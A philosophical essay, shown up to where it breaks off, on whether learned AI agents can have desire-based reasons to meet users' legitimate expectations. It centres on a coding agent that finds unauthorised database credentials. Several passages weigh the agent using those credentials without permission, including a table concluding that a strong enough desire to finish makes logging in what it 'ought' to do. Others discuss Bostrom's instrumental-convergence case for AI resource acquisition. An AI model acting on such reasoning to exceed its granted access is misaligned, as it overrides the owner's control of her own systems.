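# Whether learned AI agents can have reasons to meet others' legitimate expectations, and what their motivations must be like

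## What would it mean for an AI agent to have a reason to meet someone's expectations?

In philosophy, a reason for action is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something or that moves someone to do it. The fact that a friend is waiting at the station, for example, is a reason to leave the house. Defenders of the desire-based theory of reasons, also known as the Humean theory or subjectivism, hold that an agent has a reason to do something only because of what the agent wants. Bernard Williams and Mark Schroeder gave two of the theory's best-known versions. Opponents of the theory hold that there are also external reasons, which an agent has regardless of what it wants.

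The disagreement matters most when other people count on us. If a colleague expects you to lock up the office, but you care about neither the office nor her, do you have any reason to lock it? One desire-based reply is that most people plausibly want to be approvable, which means that others would approve of them if those others knew the relevant facts and had not been manipulated.

The same question now comes up about software. A learned agent is a system that pursues goals over several steps and gets its dispositions from training, unlike older programs, which followed hand-written rules. People give these agents access to their files and accounts and expect certain things of them. Whether a learned agent can itself have a reason to meet those expectations depends on what "reason" and "expectation" mean.

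### The credentials example

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program that moves records into her database, and she would like it done by morning. Around midnight, the agent finds a login and password for the database in an old configuration file. Nobody gave it these credentials. It can use them and finish on time, or it can message the user, who is asleep, and probably finish late. The database is hers, so she decides who gets into it, and she expects the agent to ask before using the credentials.

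If the agent does ask, saying that it "had a reason" to ask could run together several different claims. One is that the agent behaved as the user expected, which would be true even if a locked password prompt had left it no other option. Another is that the user has a reason to want this behaviour, since a stranger in her database could damage records that she cannot restore. It does not follow that the agent has a reason to ask, any more than a driver's reason to want good brakes gives the brakes a reason to work. A more demanding claim is that the agent acted for a reason, meaning that it acted on something about the situation, perhaps that nobody had authorised the login. The last claim is that the agent itself had a reason to ask, one that it would still have had if it had gone ahead and logged in. Desire theorists and their opponents disagree about this last claim, which does not follow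 from any of the others.

Philosophers commonly distinguish three kinds of reason. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an agent's doing something, whether or not the agent notices it. A motivating reason is a consideration in light of which the agent in fact acts. A merely explanatory reason is a fact that explains the action but that the agent does not weigh in deciding what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she is unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason. It is not a normative reason, because she is faithful, and infidelity would hardly count in favour of murder anyway. The fact that Othello believes Iago's story explains the killing, but it is a merely explanatory reason, because he thinks about Desdemona when he decides what to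 do, not about his own beliefs.

The coding agent can go wrong in the same ways. If the user granted access in a message at eleven and the agent has not read it, the agent asks on the basis of something false. If the agent never registers whose database it is, it may have a normative reason to ask and miss it. An agent can also get the right result by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from the literature on knowledge, in which someone leaves for an appointment because a clock shows five, and it is five, but the clock has stopped. Some philosophers conclude that the actual time did not guide this person at all. An agent that sends a query whenever the word "password" appears, even when the user has already supplied the password, would be right tonight by much the same kind of luck.

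Normative reasons also have weight. The agent can have a reason to log in, because the job would then be ready by morning, and a reason not to, because nobody gave it access. What it ought to do depends on how these reasons compare, so having a reason to ask doesn't mean that it ought to ask. Philosophers also disagree about whether a fact that an agent has no means of knowing can affect what it ought to do.

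### How developers make a learned agent

A learned agent's training partly explains what it does. The core of a coding agent is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first pretrain the network on text written by people. It predicts how a passage continues, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the true continuation more probable. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that this objective favours imitating human writing. One might hope that the network also picks up human patterns of moral judgement.

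The network is then trained by reinforcement learning. It acts, for instance by writing and running code, and a reward function assigns a number, called the reward, to what it did. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions. A coding agent's weights determine its policy because they determine how probable each next step is, given its input. The learning algorithm changes the weights so that steps that led to high reward become more probable.

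Some rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests. For qualities that automatic checks can't capture, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They ask people to compare or rate the system's outputs, train a second model to predict those judgments, and use its predictions as the reward.

After training, developers usually freeze the weights, meaning they stop changing them. The agent in the credentials example runs on frozen weights. It can read new text during the night and act differently as a result, but its policy does not change.

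Textbooks often describe a reinforcement learner as pursuing its own reward. Knoks and Slavkovik take that description at face value and examine whether reward signals could serve as reasons. They find two difficulties. First, there are usually several reasons for and against an action, but the reward function gives it a single number. This difficulty eases if rewards count for or against whole policies rather than single actions. Second, reasons come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, so one would expect them to be more than numbers that can always be added up.

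A simpler problem is that an agent's training may explain what it does without giving it a reason to do it. In the credentials example, the agent may ask tonight because an earlier attempt to use a stray password earned a low reward during training. But the reason to ask is that the database belongs to someone who has not given the agent access, and that would be a reason even if training had gone differently. Reward is also not, by definition, something the system wants, and whether training gives a system any wants at all needs a separate argument.

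### Predicting and demanding

The word "expect" covers more than one attitude. A teacher can sensibly say that she expects her students to do the reading but doesn't believe they will, whereas it makes no sense to say that you expect rain tomorrow but don't believe it will rain. Basu (2023), in *The Ethics of Expectations*, uses this contrast to show that some expectations are not predictions, or not only predictions. She also borrows Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his trolley. If the detective's list doesn't match the trolley, the mistake is in the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in the shopping.

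A user who merely predicts that the agent will stay out of the database is in the detective's position, and if the agent logs in, her prediction was wrong. If she instead demands that it stay out, she has made no mistake when it logs in, and her complaint is about what the agent did. People usually predict and demand at once, and Basu suspects it would be odd to call a demand an expectation if the person didn't at all anticipate that it would be met. She also describes an aspirational kind of expectation, as when a parent treats a child as though he will come to love mathematics. A user hardly takes that attitude to a coding agent, though the people who train one perhaps do.

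A legitimate expectation is a demand that someone is entitled to make on another person's conduct. One clear source of entitlement is ownership. If you have my bowling shoes, I can demand them back rather than ask for them as a favour, even if they fit you better. A promise has a similar effect, because it gives the other person authority over the promised act. *Against the Entitlement Model of Obligation* (Attie-Picker, 2023) starts from these cases. Attie-Picker says most philosophers assume that anyone to whom you have an obligation may demand that you fulfil it, and he denies this. Suppose a doctor is held up by an emergency on her evening to cook, and she calls her husband to ask whether he could make dinner. She cannot order him to, but if he refuses only because it is not his turn, she may fairly resent it. On Attie-Picker's view, the husband may well have had an obligation to her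 that entitled her to blame him for refusing but not to demand that he cook.

If that is right, legitimate demands cover less ground than obligations do. In the credentials example, the demand is clearly legitimate, because access to the database is the user's to give. A slightly different case is less clear. Suppose the agent discovered the missing login at nine in the evening, while the user was still at her desk, but didn't send its question until midnight. She may have had no standing to demand the earlier message, since she neither asked for progress reports nor was promised any, but she could still complain.

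### When a reasonable expectation creates an obligation

People rely on one another for many things that nobody owns or has promised. Breakey, an ethicist at Griffith University, argues that these expectations can create obligations even without tacit consent or a direct return of favours. He adapts Judith Jarvis Thomson's thought experiment in which a woman wakes to find that kidnappers have connected her to a dying violinist who needs her body to survive. In Breakey's version, a lethal disease strikes one adolescent in ten, and for decades a small community has drawn lots to decide which adult will spend nine months keeping a patient alive. Everyone has planned around the custom, and the lot now falls on a woman who never agreed to it. Breakey says he is far less sure that she may refuse than he was about the kidnapped woman, and the established expectations seem to explain much of the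 difference.

Breakey gives four conditions for an expectation to have this force, though he describes them as a slight simplification. The prediction behind the expectation must be rational, others must be relying on it, the expected conduct must not be wrong or discriminatory, and the person under the obligation must know what others expect and be able to see that it is reasonable.

The user's prediction is rational if she has evidence for it, such as the agent having asked about access in earlier sessions, or its developer describing it as working only with the permissions it receives. But suppose the agent has three times this month used passwords it came across. Her prediction is no longer rational, so Breakey's conditions no longer give the agent an obligation. If obligations could arise only through those conditions, an agent could free itself of one by flouting it often enough, which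 would be absurd. It is better to read the conditions as sufficient for an obligation but not necessary. Basu's teacher may still demand that students do the reading after a term in which none of them did, and the user may still demand that the agent keep out, because the database is still hers.

Her actions suggest that she relies on the agent to keep out. She went to bed, and she gave it free access to her project files without first searching them for old passwords, as she would have done if she had thought it would try them. But she may also have relied on having the program by morning, and told a client it would be ready. In that case the agent can't be sure of meeting both expectations tonight. They don't carry equal weight, because she counted on the agent to repair the program with the access it had, and it would be a stretch to say that she counted on its being ready by whatever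 means. Still, the expectation about the deadline gives the agent some reason to hurry, and stopping to ask her may make it miss the deadline.

The condition on wrongful conduct is easy to satisfy here, because there is nothing wrong with leaving a database alone. It matters more in other cases. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, ordinary people went very far in hurting a stranger when a scientist prompted them, and Breakey interprets their behavior as partly a response to expectations. The subjects were in an unfamiliar setting with one calm person who seemed to know what was normal, so they fell back on going along. Only one of the scientist's four prompts sounded like an order, and nobody who heard it gave in to it. A learned agent also often works in unfamiliar settings. If it went along with whoever sounded sure of themselves, it might use the login just because it read in a file that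 the job required it. Such an agent would meet many expectations, but it would meet legitimate ones only by coincidence.

It is debatable whether the agent is aware of what the user expects. She never mentioned passwords, but the idea that finding a key does not give you permission to use it is common in human writing, and an agent trained on that writing can usually state it if asked. If this does not amount to awareness, the user's demand may be fully justified and the agent may still have no obligation to meet it, since one can hardly owe people conduct that one has no way of knowing they expect.

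The four conditions leave out that a wider understanding sometimes cancels a narrower expectation. A waiter may predict, hope and even plan on a customer ordering the fish, but everybody understands that customers choose to suit themselves, so she has no obligation to him to order it. Similarly, if the user had told the agent to use anything it found in the project folder, her unspoken hope that it would leave the password alone would give it little reason to do so.

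Breakey is writing about people, and part of his argument applies to learned agents better than the rest. He bases the obligation partly on how others benefit when we conform: they avoid losses, can predict what will happen, and keep control of their plans. The user gets these benefits whatever the agent is like inside. Breakey also appeals to fairness, and here it matters that the woman in the lottery could once have been the sick adolescent. A coding agent does not obviously benefit from other people's restraint, so the fairness argument is weak in its case, and the obligation has to rest on what the user would lose and on her right not to have others interfere.

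### Expectations that come with a role

Much of what people can legitimately expect of a learned agent will depend on the job it does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should stop treating human preferences as the standard AI systems must meet, because preferences change, conflict across settings, and are sometimes unacceptable. They think a system should instead follow norms suited to its social role, which for a general-purpose assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant does not presume to know what a person prefers, leaves hard choices to that person, and respects the values of third parties. They add that human raters already do something similar when asked whether an answer is helpful or harmless, since they apply a standard rather than just reporting what they would like for themselves.

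This proposal fits the credentials example well. The user wants a finished program, but it would be presumptuous to infer that she would accept an unauthorised login to have it tonight, and a good assistant would ask. But the proposal is about what people should build. It gives developers a behaviour to aim for and users grounds for demanding it, and neither of these is yet a reason for the agent. A night porter has reasons to do what porters do partly because he took the job and is paid for it, whereas the coding agent did not take a job and is not paid. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms, and they do not count the system among the parties.

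Basu comes closer to including whoever has to meet the expectation. Writing about the heavy expectations that parents and teachers have of the young, she suggests that such an expectation wrongs a young person when the parent or teacher could not justify it to them. She explains this by asking whether the young person could come to share the end in question. For the agent, the question would be whether it could adopt the user's control over her own database as an end. An agent could be capable of wanting the user to have that control without actually wanting it.

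### The gap between legitimacy and desire

Two coding agents could come across the same configuration file, one wanting something that asking the user would serve and the other wanting only to finish the job. In both cases, the user owns the database, has the same evidence about how coding agents behave, and has gone to bed relying on that evidence. If her expectation is legitimate in one case, it is therefore legitimate in the other. Breakey's condition about awareness doesn't distinguish the cases either, because it concerns what an agent can know, and the two agents may know exactly the same things.

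On a desire-based theory, however, the two agents have different reasons. The agent that wants only to finish has a reason to ask only insofar as asking helps it finish. A believer in external reasons can say that both agents have the same reason and that one of them is unmoved by it. The desire theorist cannot say this, no matter how good the user's claim is, because the quality of the claim is only more information about the user. Basu says that the teacher's students have no reason to care about her desires as such. Similarly, on the desire-based theory, the legitimacy of a demand gives an agent a reason only if the agent has some desire to which that legitimacy is relevant.

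A desire to please the user would connect the two sides badly. It would give the agent a reason to give her what she wants even when she has no right to it, and no reason to consider the owner of some other database who will never learn that anyone accessed it. The desire theorist needs a desire for something that an agent cannot fully have while it ignores legitimate demands, whether or not anyone is watching. The desire to be approvable is meant to be such a desire.

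## How does a desire give an agent a reason?

Desire theorists agree that an agent's reasons depend on what it wants, but they disagree about how. Bernard Williams argued in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979) that an agent has reason to do only what proper deliberation could move it to do. Mark Schroeder holds that an agent has a reason to do something if it would help bring about something the agent wants, whether or not deliberation would move the agent to do it. The two tests usually give the same result, but Schroeder's may be easier to apply to a learned agent, since one can often say what would serve a goal without knowing how a neural network would deliberate about it.

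### Williams and the sound deliberative route

Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, gives Williams's preferred formula, which says that an agent has a reason to do something only if a sound deliberative route leads from its "subjective motivational set" to doing it. The set contains, roughly, whatever in an agent's psychology can move it to act. Williams included ordinary desires, dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, patterns of emotional reaction, loyalties and projects, none of which has to be selfish. A nurse who doesn't feel like staying late may still have a reason to stay, because she is loyal to her ward.

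According to *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (Finlay, 2009), Williams counts a route from a desire to an action as sound if the agent reasons validly, uses its imagination fully and starts from beliefs that contain no errors. In Williams's best-known example, a man wants a gin and tonic and is holding a bottle of petrol that he thinks is gin. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and his belief explain what he does, but Williams denies that he had a reason to do it. Without the false belief, his desire for gin would not lead him to drink what is in the bottle.

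Suppose the coding agent in the credentials example wants to stay within what the user allows, but wrongly believes she left the login there for it to use. Nothing in its present thinking moves it to ask her. It would ask if it lost the false belief, so on Williams's view it already has a reason to ask. If it only wants to finish the job, correcting the belief makes no difference, unless an unauthorised login might get it locked out before it finishes.

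An agent may have a reason because of something in its motivational set without thinking about that motivation, just as a person sees only because he has eyes, though his eyes don't appear in what he sees. The coding agent may think only about the database and its owner. It doesn't have to reason from "I want to be approvable" to "I should ask", and Queloz argues that Williams didn't mean that agents must reason this way.

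On the usual reading, which Finlay criticises, Williams argues for the view from the claim that a consideration is a reason for an agent only if believing it could motivate the agent. Believing it could do so only if something in the agent's motivational set made that possible. An external reason would be one for which the set contains nothing of this kind, so there are no external reasons.

Much depends on what "could" means. If it means "would, if the agent were ideally rational", then opponents can reply that an ideally rational agent would care about other people whatever it cared about before, and that Williams has assumed otherwise. Christine Korsgaard made an objection like this. Finlay thinks that almost everyone has misread the argument. On his reading, Williams begins with the claim that to believe a consideration is a reason for you to act is to believe that it would explain your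 acting if you deliberated soundly. This makes the argument less question-begging, but an opponent can still deny that this is what people mean by "reason".

### Schroeder's definition

In *The Humean Theory of Reasons*, Schroeder gives the example of Ronnie, who likes to dance, and Bradley, who can't stand even being near dancing. The fact that there will be dancing at a party tonight is a reason for Ronnie to go and for Bradley to stay away, and this difference plainly has something to do with their psychologies. Schroeder's account is that R is a reason for X to do A when X has a desire for p, and R helps to explain why X's doing A promotes p. For now, to promote something is to help bring it about.

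In the credentials example, p is the agent's being approvable, A is asking the user, and R is the fact that the database is hers and she hasn't given the agent access. If the agent wants to be approvable, R is a reason for it to ask, because R helps explain why people who knew the facts would be more likely to approve of it if it asked. R is the reason, and the desire explains why R is a reason for this agent. According to *A New Theory of Humean Reasons?*, Schroeder presents this account as an improvement on older Humean views, which treat the desire as the reason or part of it.

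The same critical note objects that the definition works badly for actions that are themselves what the agent wants. Ronnie surely has a reason to dance, but it is hard to find a fact that explains why dancing promotes dancing. The objection has less force in the credentials example, because asking is different from being approvable, and who owns the database helps explain how one leads to the other.

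A fact can be a reason on Schroeder's definition but not on Williams's formula. A woman might want to find her birthday present without anyone telling her where it is. It is in the shed. That fact helps explain why looking in the shed would promote her desire, so on Schroeder's definition it is a reason for her to look there. But believing it could never motivate her to look there, since once she knew where the present was, she could no longer find it unaided. If a reason has to be able to motivate the person who believes it, she has no such reason.

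Schroeder also leaves motivation out because he would rather not rely on the usual argument for the Humean theory, which he calls the Classical Argument. The argument is that reasons must be able to motivate, and only desires motivate, so every reason needs a desire. He thinks critics have found fairly conclusive faults in it. Accepting it would also commit Humeans to viewing desire as a state that lies behind every action.

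His own argument begins with a point about method. To learn what makes a shape an ellipse, you should compare ellipses with egg shapes, which are round but not ellipses. Likewise, to learn what makes a fact a reason for a particular person, you should look at reasons that some people have and others lack. If Katie needs help, that is a reason for anyone to help her, so her case doesn't show what having the reason depends on. Ronnie's case is more informative because he can be compared with Bradley, who lacks the reason Ronnie has.

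Promises also give reasons to some people and not to others. Al has promised to meet Rose at a diner for lunch and Andy has promised to visit his mother in hospital, so at noon they have reasons to go to different places. Schroeder traces this difference to a reason they share for keeping their promises, for instance that breaking a promise is a breach of trust. For Ronnie's reason to derive in the same way from a reason that everyone has to do what they want, a single fact would have to count in favour of everyone's doing whatever they want. But suppose Brett wants to finish a doctorate and also to become a rock star. His reason to work on his dissertation is that it will get him the degree, and he has a quite different reason to record an album. It is hard to think of one fact that supports both of these and Ronnie's dancing, though Schroeder admits that he can't prove there isn't one.

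If no more general reason explains Ronnie's reason, his desire must matter in some other way. Schroeder suggests that just as having three straight sides is what it is to be a triangle, having a desire that an action promotes may be part of what it is to have a reason for that action. If so, every reason involves such a state.

Schroeder claims only a presumption in favour of this conclusion. His argument assumes that all reasons have the same kind of explanation, and it supports only the claim that some psychological state helps explain each of them. He believes that this state is a desire, but defends that elsewhere. An opponent might also reply that Ronnie has a reason to go to the party because he would enjoy it and enjoyment is worth having. Heathwood argues in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* that even someone who thinks pleasure consists in a kind of desire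 can say this. The opponent would then need a different explanation for any reasons a coding agent has, since it is doubtful that a coding agent enjoys anything.

### What it takes to promote a desire

On a probabilistic account, an action promotes a desire if it makes the desire more likely to be satisfied. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin uses the career of an academic called Artie to show how hard it is to say what that likelihood should be compared with.

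If an action promotes a goal only when it makes success more probable than doing nothing would, then doing nothing can never promote a goal. But it obviously does when Artie has applied for a job that he will get only if he leaves the hiring committee alone. We could instead compare each action with not doing it. Suppose Artie can now secure the job by writing to either the head of department or the dean, and he would write to the dean if he didn't write to the head. Writing to the head guarantees success, yet on this test it doesn't promote his goal, because he would get the job anyway.

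A third suggestion is to compare the probability just after the action with the probability just before it. Artie, now employed, wants tenure. His chance of getting it is 0.95 if he publishes regularly, 0.75 if he publishes now and then, and close to zero if he never publishes. He is conscientious and very likely to publish regularly, so his chance beforehand is about 0.91. Publishing now and then would lower that to 0.75, so on this suggestion it works against his getting tenure. But surely he has some reason to publish now and then, even if he has a better reason to publish regularly.

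Sharadin's solution is to make promotion contrastive. An action promotes a goal only in comparison with another action, and it does so if the goal is more probable given the first action than given the second. Publishing occasionally promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. In the credentials example, asking promotes finishing on time compared with abandoning the job, but not compared with using the credentials.

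The main alternative is a fit-based account, on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. If someone wants to count all the grains of sand on a beach, a world in which she has counted 99 per cent of them is a better match than one in which she has counted half. This account can handle goals that nobody could fully achieve, where no action can raise the probability of success above zero. It is less plausible for goals where coming close is worth little. If the user needs a working program by morning, a nine-tenths repaired program may be of no use to her.

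DiPaolo and Behrends (2015), in *Reason to Promotion Inferences*, doubt that impossible goals support the fit-based account. A woman who wants to have no desires, for example, seems to have a reason to accept Buddhist training that would leave her with somewhat fewer. This suggests that the training promotes her impossible desire. But she probably also wants to have fewer desires, and the training would satisfy that. If she wanted either no desires or a great many, it would no longer be obvious that she had a reason to train. DiPaolo and Behrends conclude that before tracing a reason to one desire, we should look for related desires that might explain it. We should do the same with learned agents. A coding agent's desire-based reason to ask might come from wanting to be approvable, but it might also come from wanting the user's praise or wanting to avoid being switched off.

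### Promotion and the goals of AI systems

Sharadin mainly examines an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom holds that a highly intelligent system could have more or less any final goal. He also holds that acquiring resources is useful for nearly all goals, so almost any such system would have a reason to acquire them without limit, even at the expense of humans. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence. Sharadin grants that an agent has a reason to do whatever promotes its goals, and asks whether acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal.

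On the contrastive account, a desire gives an agent a reason to do one thing rather than another, so we have to specify the alternative. Nearly any goal gives a system a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources rather than none, but the system would act on that reason only if those were its options. Sharadin compares a man who has a reason, whatever he wants, to cook and eat people rather than poison. That should worry us only if he is likely to have nothing else to eat. It would be frightening if nearly any goal also gave a system a reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate amounts, but many goals do not. If you want to buy a stick of gum, one dollar will do as well as a million.

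The fit-based account doesn't support Bostrom's view either. Having an extra dollar doesn't make the world match the goal of buying gum more closely. Having more resources improves the match only when the goal is partly about having them.

Some goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, have no stopping point, and more resources do seem always to help with these. Sharadin replies that Bostrom hasn't shown that most possible goals are open-ended in this way. He also distinguishes having vast resources from trying to get them, since trying to get them is harder than settling for a moderate amount and can go wrong in worse ways. This last reply is weaker than the rest, because a very capable system might face little risk of failure. Developers also don't pick goals at random, so open-ended goals might be common in real systems even if they are rare among all possible goals. Sharadin has a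 good case that nothing so frightening follows merely from having a goal, but he agrees that particular goals could be very dangerous.

The same caution applies to reasons we would like AI systems to have. Schroeder hopes that nearly any desire can support moral reasons, but we can't assume that asking the user promotes whatever a coding agent wants. If the agent wants only to finish on time, logging in serves that desire better than asking does.

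### Actual desires and better informed ones

The man with the petrol is mistaken only about how to get what he wants, but sometimes a desire itself depends on ignorance. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they would be badly matched. Many desire theorists respond by idealising, which means looking at what an agent would want if better informed. Sobel writes mostly about what is good for a person, but he believes his argument also applies to reasons for action.

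David Enoch has challenged desire theorists to justify idealising, that is, giving informed desires more authority than uninformed ones. It makes sense to put a new battery in your watch before you check the time, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong and the battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if desires create reasons, it is unclear why informed desires should have more authority. We might suspect desire theorists of idealising just to get the answers they already believe in.

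Sobel replies that a desire based on false beliefs is, in a sense, not for the real thing. The woman wants the marriage as she imagines it. He compares correcting such a desire to carefully testing which ice cream someone likes best. The tasters might rinse their mouths between flavours and try them in different orders to get an accurate impression of each, and nobody needs to decide in advance which flavour ought to win. The information corrects the person's idea of what the options are like, which is not yet an idea of which of them is good. This seems to answer Enoch, provided we can explain what it is to understand an option accurately without assuming a view about what the agent should want.

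Desire theorists disagree about how much to idealise the agent. Williams asks only that the agent have no false beliefs. Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel also discusses, thinks actual desires are enough, as long as they are for things wanted for their own sake. On his view, the woman's disappointment would suggest that she never wanted this marriage for its own sake, and what she learns would only help her pursue what she did want. Hubin's view is attractive for learned agents because we would not need to work out what an agent would come to want if it knew more. That could be hard to work out, because we usually inform a coding agent by giving it more text, and the wording might change its behaviour independently of the information.

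Idealising the agent is different from idealising its audience, the people whose approval it wants. Being approvable involves an idealised audience, but an agent can have an ordinary, present desire to be approvable, however little it knows itself.

### Weighing the two reasons

So far we have asked when a reason exists, but the coding agent may have reasons on both sides. The simplest view about weight is that a reason weighs as much as the strength of the desire behind it multiplied by the difference that the action makes to the probability of satisfying that desire. Suppose the agent wants to finish on time and also wants to be approvable, and take some invented probabilities:

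| | Finishing on time | Being approvable |
|---|---|---|
| Using the credentials | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Asking the user | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Difference | 0.50 in favour of using them | 0.85 in favour of asking |

The 0.10 allows for the chance that the user did intend the agent to use the login, in which case fully informed people might well approve. If both desires have a strength of 1, the reason to ask weighs 0.85 and the reason to use the credentials weighs 0.50, so the agent ought to ask.

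If the desire to finish is 1.7 times as strong as the desire to be approvable, its reason weighs 1.7 × 0.50 = 0.85, and the two reasons are equally strong. If the desire to finish is any stronger, the agent ought to use the credentials. The threshold also depends on the circumstances. If the user often checks her messages at night, so that asking gives a 0.70 chance of finishing on time, using the credentials improves that chance by only 0.20. The desire to finish would then have to be more than 4.25 times as strong as the desire to be approvable to outweigh it. If the agent has no desire to be approvable, any desire to finish gives it enough reason to log in, unless something else it wants counts against doing so.

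The problem with baselines doesn't affect this comparison. Measuring both options against some third course of action would subtract the same amount from each, so the difference between them would stay the same.

What the agent ought to do can change just because it wants something more, which is an uncomfortable result. Schroeder (2007), in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, calls the assumption responsible for this result "proportionalism" and argues that Humeans need not accept it. According to *Why I'm still a proportionalist* (2016), his objection is that weight is normative and proportionalism can't account for this. A heavier reason is one that an agent ought to take more seriously, and it is unclear why a strong craving should determine what anyone ought to take seriously.

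Schroeder instead proposes what he calls the Recursive View, on which one reason outweighs another if there is better reason to place more weight on it in deliberation. These further reasons can also conflict, and we compare them in the same way until we reach a point where there are reasons on only one side. In the credentials example, a mistake could destroy records the user can't restore, which is a reason to give her ownership more weight than the deadline. If there is no reason to give the deadline more weight, the agent ought to ask, however strongly it wants to finish.

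For a Humean, the further reasons also depend on the agent's desires, but not on how strong those desires are. *Why I'm still a proportionalist* defends proportionalism against Schroeder as the simpler view and the intuitive one for a Humean to hold. If proportionalism is true, training that merely strengthens a learned agent's desire to finish can change what the agent ought to do. If Schroeder is right, strengthening the desire can't by itself change this, but the agent still needs desires that support the further reasons.

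### Too many reasons

If every desire gives an agent a reason to do whatever promotes it, agents have reasons to do a great many things. An agent that wants to finish tonight has some reason to guess the user's other passwords, or to ring her neighbours at three in the morning and ask them to wake her. Many people would say that there is no reason at all to do these things.

One reply is that people often say there is no reason to do something when they mean there is none worth mentioning. If ringing the neighbours raises the chance of finishing by one in a thousand, there may be a reason to ring them that is too slight to mention. But this reply does not work for strong desires, because on the proportional view an agent that wanted badly enough to finish would have a weighty reason to ring every house in the street.

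Schroeder argues that the objection is persuasive only if we assume proportionalism. A desire theorist who rejects proportionalism can accept that the absurd reason exists but deny that a stronger desire to finish gives it more weight. This is a good reply if the Recursive View works. Proportionalists have to reply instead that the agent has other desires that ringing the neighbours would frustrate, but this is false of some possible agents.

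### Worthless ends

Heathwood describes an argument that he considers perhaps the strongest against the view that desires provide reasons. An agent that wants to count grains of sand for its own sake can explain why it wants to go to the beach, since there is sand there to count, but it can't explain why it wants to count sand. If a desire is the ultimate source of a reason, there can be no reason for having the desire itself, and it is hard to see how a state that nothing justifies could justify anything else. If the argument is right, the agent has no reason to go to the beach.

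Desire theorists who idealise can answer part of this problem. If the agent would stop wanting to count sand once it understood what counting sand is like, they can say that it never had a reason to count sand. But an agent might understand perfectly what counting sand is like and still want to do it.

A better reply is that the argument would rule out too much. Ronnie can't say why he likes dancing either, and he still has a reason to go to the party. The opponent may answer that Ronnie enjoys dancing and that enjoyment is good, but then we can ask why its being good gives him a reason. Explanations have to stop somewhere, and on Schroeder's view they stop at what a reason is, so asking what justifies a desire in giving someone a reason makes no more sense than asking what justifies three sides in making a triangle.

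That removes the charge of arbitrariness but doesn't make the result more appealing. An informed and consistent sand-counter does have a reason to go to the beach, and desire theorists can add only that the reason may be very weak. On their view, a desire to be approvable gives reasons in exactly the same way as the desire to count sand, not because it is a nobler thing to want. Whether it can support legitimate expectations therefore depends on what it is a desire for.

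## How could wanting to be approvable give reasons to meet legitimate expectations?

If an agent wants to be approvable, a desire theorist can argue from this desire to a reason to meet a legitimate expectation:

1. The agent wants to be approvable.
2. People who legitimately expect something of the agent would disapprove of its failing them, if they knew the relevant facts and nobody had manipulated them.
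3. So meeting their expectation promotes the agent's being approvable.
4. So the agent has a reason to meet it.

Given Schroeder's definition of a reason, 3 implies 4. For a coding agent with this desire, the reason to ask is that the database belongs to the user and she has not granted access.

Premise 2 is plausible because demanding something involves minding if it isn't done. Someone who tells an agent to keep out of her database, but wouldn't mind at all if it went in, hasn't demanded anything. An exception is an emergency in which the server is failing and the agent can save her records only by logging in. She would probably be grateful if it did, so the desire to be approvable would give the agent little or no reason to keep out. But she would hardly insist on the expectation in that case anyway.

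The argument combines ideas from Adam Smith, T. M. Scanlon and Bernard Williams, and has no single author. The closest recent view is perhaps the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe's, which builds on Smith.

### Praise and praiseworthiness

Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, distinguishes wanting praise from wanting to be praiseworthy, which means being a proper object of praise even if nobody gives it. He thinks people naturally want both. His evidence is how we react to praise we know is mistaken. If someone admires you for a rescue that another person carried out, or for motives you didn't have, you can't take much pleasure in it because, Smith says, the admirer "applauds not us, but another person". Some people do enjoy undeserved applause, such as the liar who entertains a party with adventures he never had, but Smith considers them vain and rather foolish.

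Guilt provides similar evidence. Smith describes a man who has committed a terrible crime and is certain that nobody will find out. The man still imagines how others would look at him if they knew, and feels some of the shame he would feel if they did. Smith adds that criminals whom nobody suspected have sometimes confessed and accepted their punishment. A wish to avoid blame can't explain these confessions, since confessing brings blame. These are one man's observations of human beings, but they make it plausible that people want something besides a good reputation.

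According to Smith, a desire for approval alone could only have made people wish to seem fit for society, so they would have faked virtue and hidden vice. To care about really being fit for it, they also had to want to deserve approval. He doesn't think this second desire makes them indifferent to others' actual opinions. For example, Jean Calas, whom the authorities in Toulouse executed for a murder he had not committed, seemed at the end to mind the disgrace more than the cruelty of his death.

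Ben-Moshe makes this psychology part of a theory of reasons. He told Cheng (2026), in *Nir Ben-Moshe’s new book draws on Adam Smith to explore morality*, that the Humean theory seems to imply that people have too few reasons, because moral demands are supposed to bind us whatever we want. He answers that most people have a "desire to be worthy of approval", which explains why they are, or should be, committed to the authority of Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined observer who has all the relevant information and takes no side. The view is still Humean because these reasons depend on a desire, but nearly everyone has such reasons.

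The spectator is supposed to develop out of ordinary experience. We judge other people, notice them judging us, and learn to see ourselves as they do. We then realise that some of our judges don't know the facts and that others have a personal stake. Since we want to be worthy of approval, not just to get it, we come to imagine a judge who knows the facts and has no personal stake.

### Who would approve, and what would they know?

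Whether an agent is approvable depends on who belongs to its audience, which has to include at least the people whose legitimate expectations are at stake. In the credentials example, that means including the competitor as well as the user. If the user were the whole audience, the agent's desire to be approvable would give it no reason to stay out of a competitor's database that she would love it to look through.

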